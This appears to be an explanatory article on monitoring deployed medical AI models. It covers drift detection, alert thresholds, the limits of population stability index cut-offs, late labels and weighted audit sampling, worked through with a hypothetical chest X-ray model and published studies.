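# Monitoring a Deployed AI System's Predictions and Group Results to Decide What People Should Investigate

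## How a monitor turns predictions into investigations

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring its performance on the cases it handles in use to find out whether it still works as well as it did when its owners approved it. Testing before release cannot show this, because patients, equipment and working habits keep changing after release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give monitoring three purposes: to confirm that a system runs reliably in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs and changes in the data, and to find unexpected consequences of using it somewhere new. They also say that the field's best practices, and even its vocabulary, are only beginning to form.

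A hypothetical model reads 20,000 X-rays a week for a hospital network, and 8% of them show disease. The model flags 2,000 scans (10%), including 90% of those that show disease. Radiologists read every flagged scan and a random 500 of the 18,000 unflagged ones. One small clinic's patients account for 400 scans a week (2%).

Now the clinic replaces its scanner. The new images look slightly different, and the model catches only half of the disease on them. About 32 of the clinic's patients have disease each week, and the model now misses 16 of them instead of 3. Nothing crashes, and every scan still gets a score in the right format. Across the whole network, the model's accuracy falls from 96.4% to 96.3%. The weekly total of flags falls by 13, but chance alone moves it by about 40 in either direction.

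Failures of this kind happen in real hospitals. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, examined 2.9 million predictions from a New York model that estimates whether patients will miss their appointments. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Those appointments made up 0.07% of all predictions, so no overall figure could have exposed the gap. In a Swiss intensive care unit, the same team found that a warning model's risk scores fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as a patient's last blood test got older, which would have reassured doctors even when the patient was about to deteriorate.

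### The loop, step by step

Monitoring starts with a log. For each X-ray, the hospital stores the time, the model version, the score and whether the model flagged the scan, along with the site, the scanner and the patient's age band. It adds the radiologist's finding later, if there is one. MedLog, the logging format that Noori and colleagues propose, has nine fields: a header, the model, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, the internal artifacts, the outputs, the outcomes and the feedback. The program writes the first fields when someone calls the model and attaches outcomes when they arrive, so a record exists even if the prediction fails. The hospital can compare scanners later only if it logs which one took each X-ray. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, asks hospitals to collect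 details such as the equipment manufacturer.

Next, the monitor computes a statistic over a window, either a stretch of time or a number of cases. The simplest statistic is the flag rate, the share of scans the model marks as positive, here over one week. The monitor then compares the statistic with its value in a baseline, a period or dataset that represents normal behaviour. The clinic's baseline is 40 flags a week, and the average after the scanner change is 27. If the gap crosses a threshold, the monitor sends an alert, a message that someone should investigate.

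The alert doesn't show what caused it. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, gives the example of a shopping site where visits by younger users suddenly drop in the data feeding a model. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the team should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how young people shop, the model needs retraining. If someone has altered a data format upstream, the team has to repair the pipeline. The statistic looks the same in all three cases. At the clinic, an investigator would check the log for what changed and when, then have radiologists read a batch of recent unflagged scans from there.

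The team acts only after it has found the cause. The hospital might send all of the clinic's scans back to radiologists until the model works well on the new images. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, likewise advises finding the precise cause before refining a model, and *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as one option after an investigation. This caution makes sense because, in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, which tested models for breast cancer diagnosis, the same software update improved two models and worsened a third. Last, the team records what it found, which saves the next investigator some work and, over time, lets the team see what share of alerts pointed to a real problem.

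*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) divides the same process into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. It finds that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the setup and most of the investigating. The evidence comes mainly from descriptions of tools, since only 9 of the 78 sources that present an approach or tool evaluated it in live production.

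A British trial followed most of this loop, with people doing the comparison at a scheduled review. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography model silently beside human readers at two London screening services. They had set its threshold using scans from about eight years earlier. After two weeks, cancer outcomes were not yet available, so they checked what share of women the model would have called back for more tests. The model's rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Their target allowed the model to be at most two percentage points above the human, so they raised the threshold. In the following weeks, the model's rate at the first service fell to 6.7%, which met the target at two points above the human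 reader. At the second service it fell only to 10%, still more than five points above, so that service needed another look.

### One doubtful case, or a pattern across many

Hospitals can also use software to pick out single predictions that a person should check. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five extra models to look for bleeding in the brain and ran them beside a commercial tool. When few of the five agreed with the tool, the radiologist knew to read that scan more closely. Unlike a weekly statistic, this warning reaches the radiologist while the patient's scan is still on the screen.

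But the method depends on the extra models failing on different cases from the main one. The commercial tool got 592 of the 2,919 test scans wrong, and all five extra models agreed with it on 138 of those. Most of these 138 scans showed very faint bleeds or other features that looked like bleeding. A new scanner could easily cause the same problem if every model was trained on the old scanner's images.

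From here on, "monitor" means a tool that looks for patterns across many cases. Each of the clinic's 16 missed patients has an ordinary-looking scan and an ordinary low score, so no single case need raise suspicion. The evidence is that one site produced a third fewer flags than usual. The alert therefore goes to whoever is responsible for the model, so that they can investigate what has changed. The two methods work well together, and a monitor can also track whether the number of doubtful cases is rising.

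### Counting right and wrong predictions

The model's owners need the label for each case, meaning its true outcome, to judge the model's predictions. They can sort a normal week's X-rays by prediction and label to get four counts, which make up a confusion table.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,440 true flags | 560 false flags | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 160 misses | 17,840 correctly left alone | 18,000 |
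| Total | 1,600 | 18,400 | 20,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of diseased scans that the model flags, is 90% (1,440 of 1,600). The false-positive rate, the share of healthy scans that it flags, is about 3% (560 of 18,400). Precision, the share of flagged scans that are diseased, is 72% (1,440 of 2,000). Accuracy, the share of all scans that the model gets right, is 96.4%, but it is a poor guide here because a model that never flagged anything would score 92%.

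A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the scans it gives a 30% chance of disease turn out to be diseased. In the example, a calibrated model's probabilities would average 72% over the flagged scans and 0.9% over the unflagged ones. A poorly calibrated model can still rank patients in the right order. The New York appointments model had a calibration gap of 26.8 percentage points in the evenings.

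In practice, the hospital never sees the whole table. Radiologists read all the flagged scans, so the top row is complete, but the hospital has to estimate the bottom row from the audit sample of 500 randomly chosen unflagged scans, which finds four or five misses in a typical week. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests the same kind of random check for systems that report normal X-rays without a radiologist, because the usual audits of disagreements between readers are impossible without a human reader.

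### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the inputs, P(X), in the distribution of the true outcomes, P(Y), or in the relation between them, P(Y | X), which is the probability of an outcome given the inputs.

The clinic's scanner is a case of input drift, because the images changed while the patients stayed the same. Kelly and colleagues saw this drift between two machines from a single manufacturer. The AI would have recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on the older one. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) simulated a software update that sharpened mammograms, and the balance between missed cancers and false flags shifted immediately. In their tests on unfamiliar scanners, the model could still rank cancers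 above healthy scans, but the old cut-off score no longer fit the new images.

Outcomes can also become more or less frequent. Suppose disease in the X-ray example falls from 8% to 6% of scans while the model treats diseased and healthy scans exactly as before. It now makes 1,080 true flags and about 570 false ones, so precision drops from 72% to 65% although the model itself is no worse. Something similar happened to a risk model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients likely to die or enter hospital within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's scores from 2016 and 2020. The outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients, and precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, with 18,288 more false positives. Accuracy would not have revealed the drop, because it was 89.9% in both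 years. Neither would the flag rate, because the analysis always counted the top tenth of scores as high risk. The rarer outcome may not explain the whole drop, since 19 of the model's inputs had also shifted, but rebuilding the model without those inputs did not reduce the drift.

The third kind, which researchers call concept drift, changes how the inputs relate to the outcome. In New York, heat waves, floods and storms raised missed appointments by about 5.5 percentage points on average, and the model got worse at predicting who would come. A patient with the same record behaved differently in a storm. For the X-ray model, the equivalent might be a wider definition of the disease. The same image would get the same score, but the right answer would have changed. Watching images and scores alone will not reveal this, so someone has to look at outcomes too.

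Telling the kinds of shift apart matters because the remedies differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a new scanner and a change in disease frequency can move a model's outputs in much the same way. Adjusting the outputs often works for a change in frequency, but it can make calibration much worse when the cause is a new scanner.

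Drift can also be harmless. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tracked a model's performance on 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached an Ontario hospital system. A test that used the images and the model's outputs detected the change after some delay, but the model's average ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones stayed about the same. The model could have become worse at detecting particular diseases without changing the average much, or the drift may have had little effect. A drift alert is therefore a reason to check performance, but it cannot replace that check.

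### False alarms and missed failures

Each time the monitor checks a statistic, one of four things happens.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Something is really wrong | Failure caught, after some delay | Missed failure |
| Nothing that matters has changed | False alarm | Correct silence |

A higher alert threshold produces fewer false alarms but slower detection, as the clinic's weekly flags show. Suppose the monitor sends an alert when the weekly number of flags falls at least 12 below the usual 40. If only chance moves the count, a false alarm occurs about once every 43 weeks. After the scanner change, the alert arrives in 1.6 weeks on average, by which time the model has missed about 21 more patients than it would have on the old scanner. Raising the threshold to a drop of 18 reduces false alarms to about one every 22 years, but it increases the average detection delay to 5.7 weeks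 and the number of extra missed patients to about 73.

The lower threshold is clearly better for a single clinic. But a network tracking fifty groups of this size would get more than one false alarm a week with it, and people who receive many useless alerts start to ignore them.

Small groups make it harder to choose a warning threshold, because their results vary more by chance. In the Swiss intensive care unit, Noori and colleagues tracked the gap in performance between men and women. Early in 2026 their statistic reached 0.231, just over its warning threshold of 0.225, and then fell back. They attributed the spike to small numbers of patients in some time windows. With a slightly higher threshold, nobody would have had to investigate, but a real gap of the same size would also have gone unnoticed.

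*KAISEN* (2026), a study of monitoring for clinical risk models, measured the trade-off by planting 48 artificial shifts in patient data. At its middle threshold, the monitor caught 40 of them, after an average of 2.5 windows or roughly 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. All 27 came from one of the three patient cohorts, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another, so the same threshold was too sensitive for one cohort and not sensitive enough for another. The strictest threshold produced no false alarms, but the study warns against choosing it for that reason alone, since a degraded model goes on scoring patients until the alert comes. The average delay can also mislead because it covers only the shifts that the monitor caught, so it does not rise when a strict threshold misses a failure altogether.

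## Tracking the distribution of predictions

A team usually watches a model's predictions first because they are available as soon as the model has run, while true outcomes can take months. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Staff usually knew within three days whether a patient had moved to intensive care, but a confirmed diagnosis took two to eight weeks. Outcomes in breast screening take even longer, and Kelly and colleagues used 39 months of follow-up to determine which women had cancer. By contrast, the monitoring platform that Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* displayed its results about 20 seconds after a chest X-ray arrived.

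The prediction distribution is how often the model gives each output or score over a period. A monitor can compare this week's distribution with the baseline using a few summary statistics or a single number that measures the distance between the two distributions.

### Simple summaries

The flag rate is the easiest summary to understand, and in a large system even small changes in it can be detected. For 20,000 scans and a normal rate of 10%, the standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation, is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 20,000), or 0.21 percentage points. If the rate rises to 13%, it has moved 14 standard errors, and chance is very unlikely to be the explanation. The rise also gives the radiologists 600 more flagged scans to read that week, which matters even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

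For the clinic's 400 scans, the standard error is 1.5 points. The fall from 40 flags to 27 after the scanner change is therefore only 2.2 standard errors, although the fault is far more serious. The formula also assumes that the rate varies from week to week only by chance. Kelly and colleagues found that both the AI's and the human readers' results swung widely from week to week, so a team should check how much the rate moved in ordinary baseline weeks before relying on the formula.

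When scores move without crossing the cut-off, the mean score changes but the flag rate doesn't. If the X-ray model is well calibrated, its scores average 0.08, because 8% of scans show disease. A fault that reduced every score by 10% would lower the average to 0.072, even if few scans lost their flag.

Quantiles show where in the distribution the scores have moved. The 90th percentile, for example, is the score that 90% of scans fall below, and in the baseline it equals the X-ray model's cut-off. Most scans score close to zero, so the upper quantiles are the informative ones here. Quantiles matter even more for a system that always flags a fixed share of cases, like the veterans' risk model that Kolla and colleagues studied, because the score a patient needs to reach the top tenth can change even though the share flagged does not.

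A team can also track the share of low-confidence outputs. For a yes-or-no model, these are scores near the middle of the scale, such as those between 0.3 and 0.7. Unfamiliar images often push scores towards the middle, so a rising share can be an early sign of trouble. But a model can also be confidently wrong. The clinic's missed patients got ordinary low scores, not middling ones, so this share might not have changed.

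The last summary is the gap between the average prediction and the average outcome. Sculley and colleagues at Google recommended it as a basic check in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), where they called it "prediction bias". They also noted that a useless model can pass. If 8% of X-rays show disease, a model that gives every X-ray a score of 0.08 has no gap. But a new gap can still reveal a change. Suppose doctors adopt a wider definition of the disease, so that 10% of scans now count as diseased. If the model's scores still average 0.08, a gap of two percentage points appears as soon as the outcomes arrive.

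Kopanitsa's results suggest that errors of this kind can appear early. One of the four systems predicted which inpatients would soon need intensive care. In its first six months, the chance that it scored a patient who needed intensive care above one who didn't fell only from 82% to 81%. Over the same months, its calibration intercept, which is close to zero when predictions are right on average, moved from 0.02 to −0.18, and it later reached −0.36. A team that monitored only how well the system ranked patients would have noticed the problem much later.

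### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, is probably the best-known distance of this kind. The team sorts scores into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin now, pᵢ, with its share in the baseline, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

A bin adds a positive amount to the PSI if its share has grown or shrunk, and nothing if its share is unchanged. With only two bins, flagged and unflagged, a rise in the flagged share from 10% to 13% gives 0.03 × ln(0.13/0.10) + (−0.03) × ln(0.87/0.90), which is about 0.009. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that PSI becomes infinite when a category appears in one population but not in the other, so teams have to merge small bins or leave empty ones out.

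The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic needs no bins. If F(x) is the share of current scores at or below x, and F₀(x) is the same share in the baseline, then:

KS = max |F(x) − F₀(x)|

KS is the largest difference between the two distributions in the share of cases below any single cut-off. When the flag rate rises by three percentage points, KS is at least 0.03. With a fixed baseline and continuous scores, KS exceeds 1.36/√n by chance about one time in twenty, where n is the number of cases. That limit is 0.0096 for the whole network, so the rise is well above it. For the clinic the limit is 0.068, and the fall in flags guarantees only that KS is at least 0.033. The formula doesn't hold if the model gives only a few distinct scores. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* that the right limit then depends on the baseline distribution.

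The Wasserstein distance measures how far the scores have moved. It is the total area between the same two curves:

W = ∫ |F(x) − F₀(x)| dx

The Wasserstein distance, W, is the smallest average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, in the same units as the scores. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and, in a batch of 20,000 scans, 600 that would normally score 0.15 now score 0.25. The flag rate rises from 10% to 13%, and W is 0.003. If those 600 scans instead score 0.95, the flag rate, the two-bin PSI and the KS statistic are the same, but W is 0.024, eight times as large. A slight brightening of the images might explain the first shift, whereas in the second the model now scores hundreds of doubtful scans as almost certain to show disease.

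### The customary PSI limits

By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means no action is needed, 0.1 to 0.25 means someone should investigate, and anything higher means the population has changed enough to consider rebuilding the model. Potgieter and colleagues trace these limits to Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring, which didn't connect them to sample size or any defined amount of change. Yurdakul's *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018) likewise observes that people use them without reference to the rate of false alarms or missed changes.

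The PSI limits of 0.1 and 0.25 work badly on the X-ray example. The rise in flags from 10% to 13% of scans was 14 standard errors from normal, but its PSI is 0.009, less than a tenth of the lower limit. The flag rate would have to reach about 21% before the two-bin PSI hit 0.1, and about 29% before it hit 0.25. If the rate instead fell from 10% to 3%, the model could be missing most of the disease, and PSI would still be only 0.09. Using more bins doesn't necessarily help. With ten equal bins, the rise to 13% still gives 0.009 if all the extra scans land in the top bin and the other nine shrink evenly.

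The same thing happens with real figures. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the AI's recall rate was 6.3% on the older mammography machines and 10.9% on the newer ones. The PSI between these rates is 0.028, which is conventionally interpreted as no change.

With small samples, by contrast, PSI can exceed the limits through chance alone. If the baseline is fixed and nothing has changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the sample size and B is the number of bins. That distribution has a mean of B − 1, so PSI averages about (B − 1)/n even without a real change. The figures for ten bins follow.

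| Cases in the window | Average PSI when nothing has changed | PSI that chance exceeds one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 400 (the clinic in one week) | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| 20,000 (the network in one week) | 0.00045 | 0.00085 |

A group with 90 scans a week would cross the 0.1 PSI limit in about 44% of weeks even if nothing was wrong. Comparing each week with the previous one instead of a fixed baseline causes more false alarms, because both samples then vary by chance. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) gives the limit for two samples of size n as 2/n times the chi-square value, twice the limit for a fixed baseline. With 90 scans a week, the average PSI between two ordinary weeks would be 0.2.

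Potgieter and colleagues checked the 0.25 limit by simulation. With 50 cases, ten equal bins and no change, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of a million runs. With 500 cases and a moderate real shift, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of runs. They count both results against the limit, but the second is weaker evidence than it appears because they chose a shift with a true index of 0.1. A large sample should therefore give a value near 0.1, which already falls in the band for investigation.

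Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, found the same weakness in a simulated month of daily monitoring on unchanged data with 14 input features. With a PSI limit of 0.2 and ten bins, false alarms occurred on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, on 29 days with 100 cases and on 1.6 days, on average, with 200. A KS test on the same data gave alarms on an average of 0.4 days at most, and Singh recommends it as a default. The comparison may make KS look better than it is, however, because a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate should give an alarm on about 1.5 of 30 unchanged days.

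Limits that depend on the sample size, like those in the table, can still flag shifts too small to matter when the sample is large. In a network with 20,000 scans a week, a rise from 10% to 10.5% is 2.4 standard errors, but few hospitals would want to investigate it. Potgieter and colleagues propose deciding in advance how large a shift is tolerable, then testing whether the data show a larger one. Their index, Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ, is the basis of a standard chi-square test, and the tolerance might be a change of five percentage points in any bin. If the X-ray network tolerated a change of one percentage point in either direction, a flag rate of 13% would still be about nine standard errors beyond the tolerance, while 10.5% would raise no alert. Setting a tolerance seems a better starting point than the cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.25, because the people responsible for the model have to say what size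 of change matters to them.

### Allowing for a change in the patients

The share of scans flagged also depends on the patients. Kelly and colleagues compared two machines and found a recall rate of 10.9% among 4,692 women scanned on the newer one (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 11.8%) and 6.3% among 77,840 scanned on the older one (6.1% to 6.4%). They describe this as a doubling, although the rate was 1.7 times as high. The confidence intervals are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the difference. But the two groups were different women, and the clinics with newer machines may have served people with a different risk of cancer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the patients.

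One remedy is to compare the model with people who read the same cases, as Kelly and colleagues did in their live trial. Any change in the women being screened should affect both recall rates. But human readers change too. At the first service, the AI just met its target after the team raised the threshold, but the human reader's rate had risen from 3.8% to 4.7%. If the human reader's rate had stayed at 3.8%, the AI would have missed the target by almost a percentage point.

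When nobody reads every case, a team can use case-mix adjustment to calculate how many flags to expect from the patients who came. Suppose the X-ray model normally flags 16% of patients over 65 and 6% of younger ones, and 40% of patients are over 65. The overall rate is then 10%. If a winter outbreak raises the older share to 70%, the expected rate becomes 0.7 × 16% + 0.3 × 6%, which is 13%. The change in patients' ages would then fully account for the alarming rise of 14 standard errors. At the clinic, where the patients hadn't changed, the expected count would still be 40 flags, compared with the 27 observed.

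Luis and colleagues applied this idea to two commercial chest X-ray tools. For each finding a tool could report, such as a mass or an enlarged vessel, they used baseline cases to fit a model that predicted the chance of a positive output from the patient's age and sex. They then went through later X-rays in order, keeping a running score (a type of control chart) of whether positive outputs were more or less frequent than expected. They used one chart to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive output and another to detect a halving.

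The less expected an output is, the more it changes the score. In the chart for detecting a doubling, a positive output adds 0.51 if the expected chance of a positive was 20%, and 0.67 if it was 2%. A negative output subtracts 0.18 at 20% and 0.02 at 2%. The team set the alarm limits by simulating 5,000 stable histories for each finding, so that about 5% of stable charts would trigger an alarm by chance.

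Most findings stayed stable over the 898 X-rays from one hospital site. The first tool reported one type of lung opacity more often than expected and two abnormalities of the aorta less often. The second reported masses in the middle of the chest more often than expected. These four signals are weak evidence of real drift, because charting forty findings in both directions would produce four false signals on average at that error rate, and Luis and colleagues didn't correct for the number of charts. They adjusted only for age and sex, and had no true outcomes to check whether the tools had become less accurate. The X-rays came from the archive, so the study didn't test the charts on a live service. A second site processed 564 X-rays, but its raw monitoring data expired after 30 days, before anyone had extracted them. The study still shows that a hospital can run such charts on tools it didn't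 build, using only their outputs and basic patient details.

Adjustment can also hide a fault. If the clinic's monitor included scanner type among the patient details, the number of flags it predicted for the new scanner would soon fall, and the drop would disappear from the chart. It is safer to adjust for things that ought to change the number of flags, such as age or the reason for the scan, and to leave out equipment, software and site. The team should also keep displaying the unadjusted flag rate, because an outbreak that sends the radiologists 600 extra scans is a problem for them even if the model is working correctly.

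### How often a drift alert means lost accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much attention these alerts deserve. The alerts can come years before outcomes do, as the two-week check in the breast-screening trial did. But drift can be harmless, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. They propose recreating an observed shift in old, labelled data to estimate its effect on the model. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with risk decisions such as fraud detection, goes further and argues that a shift should not trigger intervention unless it makes decisions worse.

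The most direct measurement comes from *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), which tested the effect of 14 shifts on two pretrained models that make predictions from tabular data. Seven shifts counted as harmful, with an accuracy loss of more than 4.8 percentage points. The study then ran 16 monitoring methods on batches of 128 cases, with each method set to give a false alarm on 5% of unchanged batches. A test that compared the models' output probabilities with the baseline went off, on average, for 88% of batches with a harmful shift and 53% of batches with a harmless one. For a test based on the models' confidence, the figures were 95% and 55%.

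If harmful and harmless shifts were equally common, about 62% of the output test's alerts on shifted data would point to a real loss. That is better than the 50% expected by chance, but more than a third of the alerts would still lead people to investigate harmless changes. On a dataset about people's incomes, the test raised an alert for every batch even though accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. Nguyen and colleagues designed their own method to avoid such alerts, but the better of its two versions still raised them for 43% of harmless batches.

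These figures depend on where the line falls between harmful and harmless shifts. Two of the seven "harmless" shifts lowered the models' accuracy by 4.4 and 4.5 points, just under the limit. The output test flagged 98% of batches in the first and 36% in the second. A hospital would probably want to know about a loss of that size, so the averages somewhat understate the test's performance.

Drift tests can also miss real drops in accuracy. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same lead author, reports results on three datasets in which accuracy was known to have dropped. With batches of 50 cases, a test on the prediction distribution detected the problem in 87% of batches of tissue slides from new hospitals, 46% of batches of heart patients and 12% of batches of everyday photographs. The researchers had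 allowed a 10% false-alarm rate, so 12% is little better than chance. In the 2026 comparison, a similar test detected the same change in photographs 89% of the time, with larger batches and a different kind of model. Because detection rates vary this much, a team has to measure the rate for its own system.

Much of the dispute concerns what happens after an alert. If an alert leads straight to retraining, a false alert can do damage. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) tested models that learn continuously from a stream of data. In 12 of 29 combinations of model, data and drift detector, more correct alarms went with a higher error rate, and in two they went with a lower one. This evidence is fairly fragile because the result changed considerably when the researchers altered the rule for which alarms counted as correct. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) cites research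 in which detectors that fired more often led to better models, up to a point. It also explains that such results prove little about the alarms themselves, because a model can improve after frequent updates whether or not the detector has found real drift, and in real data there is often no way to check whether it has.

A false alarm does much less harm if an alert leads only to a closer look. At the clinic, radiologists could read 100 recent unflagged scans and expect to find about four missed cases of disease, compared with about one before the scanner change. That is a modest amount of work if the alarm turns out to be false. The team can also check for missing or late input data before it asks anyone to read scans. In all four of Kopanitsa's systems, calibration worsened as missing inputs increased (standardised coefficients from −0.21 to −0.42), while changes in patient demographics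 had almost no association with it (−0.03 to −0.06). All four systems belonged to one organisation, and an association doesn't prove that missing data caused the decline, but these checks take little effort and also need no outcome data.

Monitoring a model's scores can't detect concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so no alert prompts people to investigate. The model's score depends only on its input, so every statistic computed from the scores also keeps the same distribution. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of models that rank stocks, proves that when only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, no summary of the scores can detect the change better than chance. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated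 such a change in two domains, and all of its label-free measures stayed at exactly zero in every window. That result follows from the set-up, so it illustrates the limit more than it tests it. In practice, the concern is fraud, because criminals have a reason to make their transactions look like everyone else's.

The wider definition of disease has the same effect on the X-ray model. An extra 400 scans a week now count as diseased. If the model flags none of them, its sensitivity falls from 90% to 72%, but it still flags 2,000 scans. Every score is the same as before, so PSI, KS and the Wasserstein distance are no higher than in an ordinary week. If the radiologists apply the new definition to their 500 random unflagged scans, the audit will reveal the failure almost immediately, because they will find about 16 misses in a week instead of four or five.

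## Measuring errors when true outcomes arrive late or for only some cases

The hospital depends on that audit for labels on the scans the model did not flag. Radiologists read the flagged scans within days, so the team soon knows the week's precision.

Misses are much harder to count, because the audit finds only 4.4 of the 160 on average. Each audited scan represents 36 unflagged ones, so the team multiplies the misses it finds by 36. If the audit finds four misses, the team estimates 144 across the network and a sensitivity of 90.9%. If it finds five, the estimates are 180 and 88.9%. In about 95% of ordinary weeks the audit finds between one and eight misses, so the estimated sensitivity can range from 83% to 98% even when nothing has changed.

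### Late labels

A model that predicts future events has no labels until those events happen. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) points out that wrong predictions may already have caused harm by then.

Late labels can also make estimates wrong, because the labels that arrive first are rarely typical. Suppose the hospital had no audit and learned of a miss only when the patient came back ill. If 16 of a week's 160 missed patients return within a month, the estimated sensitivity at that point is 98.9% (1,440 of 1,456), and it falls as the others return. The most recent weeks always look best because their missed patients have had the least time to return, so a new fault is hidden at first.

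Late labels can also make a model look better than it is. For example, if a model predicts whether patients will be back in hospital within 30 days, a patient who returns on day three gets a label that day, but a patient who stays well has none until day 30. If the team calculates precision as labels come in, it will look perfect or nearly perfect for the first month, because the only flagged patients with labels are those who were readmitted. The team can avoid both problems by comparing patients after the same length of follow-up, such as this March's and last March's patients at 30 days.

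### Labels only for the cases the model selected

If radiologists read only flagged scans, they would never record a miss, so sensitivity would appear to be 100% however bad the model became. Medical statisticians have called this problem verification bias for decades. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, describe the classic case, in which a test result affects whether a patient gets the definitive examination, such as a biopsy.

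An audit fixes this only if the team weights the results. In a typical week the hospital has 2,500 labelled scans, of which 2,000 were flagged and 500 were audited. Pooling them without weights gives badly wrong figures, because flagged scans are 80% of the labelled set but only 10% of the workload. Counting each audited scan 36 times restores the proportions.

| | Labelled scans pooled as they stand | Audited scans counted 36 times |
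|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.7% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 53% | 3% |
| Accuracy | 77% | 96.4% |

### Designing the audit sample

When an AI system reports normal X-rays with no radiologist involved, a later audit is almost the only source of labels for them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists re-read a random selection. It argues that waiting for staff to report harm is not enough, because they seldom file reports about medical devices. The proposal is for future use in the UK, where the law still requires a human to sign each report.

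The article doesn't say how many scans radiologists should audit, and they need to audit more when the system misses fewer abnormal scans. It cites studies in which such systems had a sensitivity above 99% but correctly cleared only 28% to 67% of healthy patients. Suppose the X-ray model were set to 99% sensitivity and cleared half of the healthy scans. It would then call 9,216 scans a week normal, 16 of them wrongly, and an audit of 500 would find less than one miss a week. Radiologists would have to read about 2,560 scans a week to find the 4.4 misses they find now. They would also have to agree on what "normal" means. The article reports no consensus on this, and one radiologist could count an old patient's chronic changes as a miss when another would not.

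For the original model, an audit of 500 scans gives a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points on sensitivity. Reading 2,000 scans or pooling four weeks of audits would halve that error. Pooling requires no extra reading, but a fault would take longer to show. The hospital can also choose the sample size based on a fault it wants to catch. If sensitivity fell to 80%, an audit of 500 scans would find nine or more misses in about half of all weeks, compared with 4% of ordinary weeks. If a one-in-two chance of noticing the fault in the first week is too low, the hospital needs a larger sample.

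The team can also use stratified sampling, which divides the scans into groups (strata) and samples each one separately. Suppose the 3,000 unflagged scans with the highest scores contain 120 of the 160 misses, and the other 15,000 contain 40. If the team read 250 scans from each group, it would find on average ten misses in the high-score group, where each scan has a weight of 12 because it represents 12 scans, and 0.7 in the other, where each has a weight of 60. The weighted total would average 160 misses (120 + 40), with a standard error of 61, compared with 76 for a purely random sample of 500. A purely random sample would need about 750 scans to match that precision. If the team ignored the weights and treated its 500 scans as a purely random sample, it would estimate 384 misses and a sensitivity of 79%.

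Splitting the 500 scans in proportion to layer size would bring almost no benefit here, with a standard error of 75. The gain comes from reading more scans in layers where errors are common. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, nevertheless assume a proportional split, reasoning that nobody knows how errors vary between layers without already having many labels. That is true of a new system, but a hospital that has audited 500 scans a week for a year has 26,000 labels and a fair idea of where the misses are.

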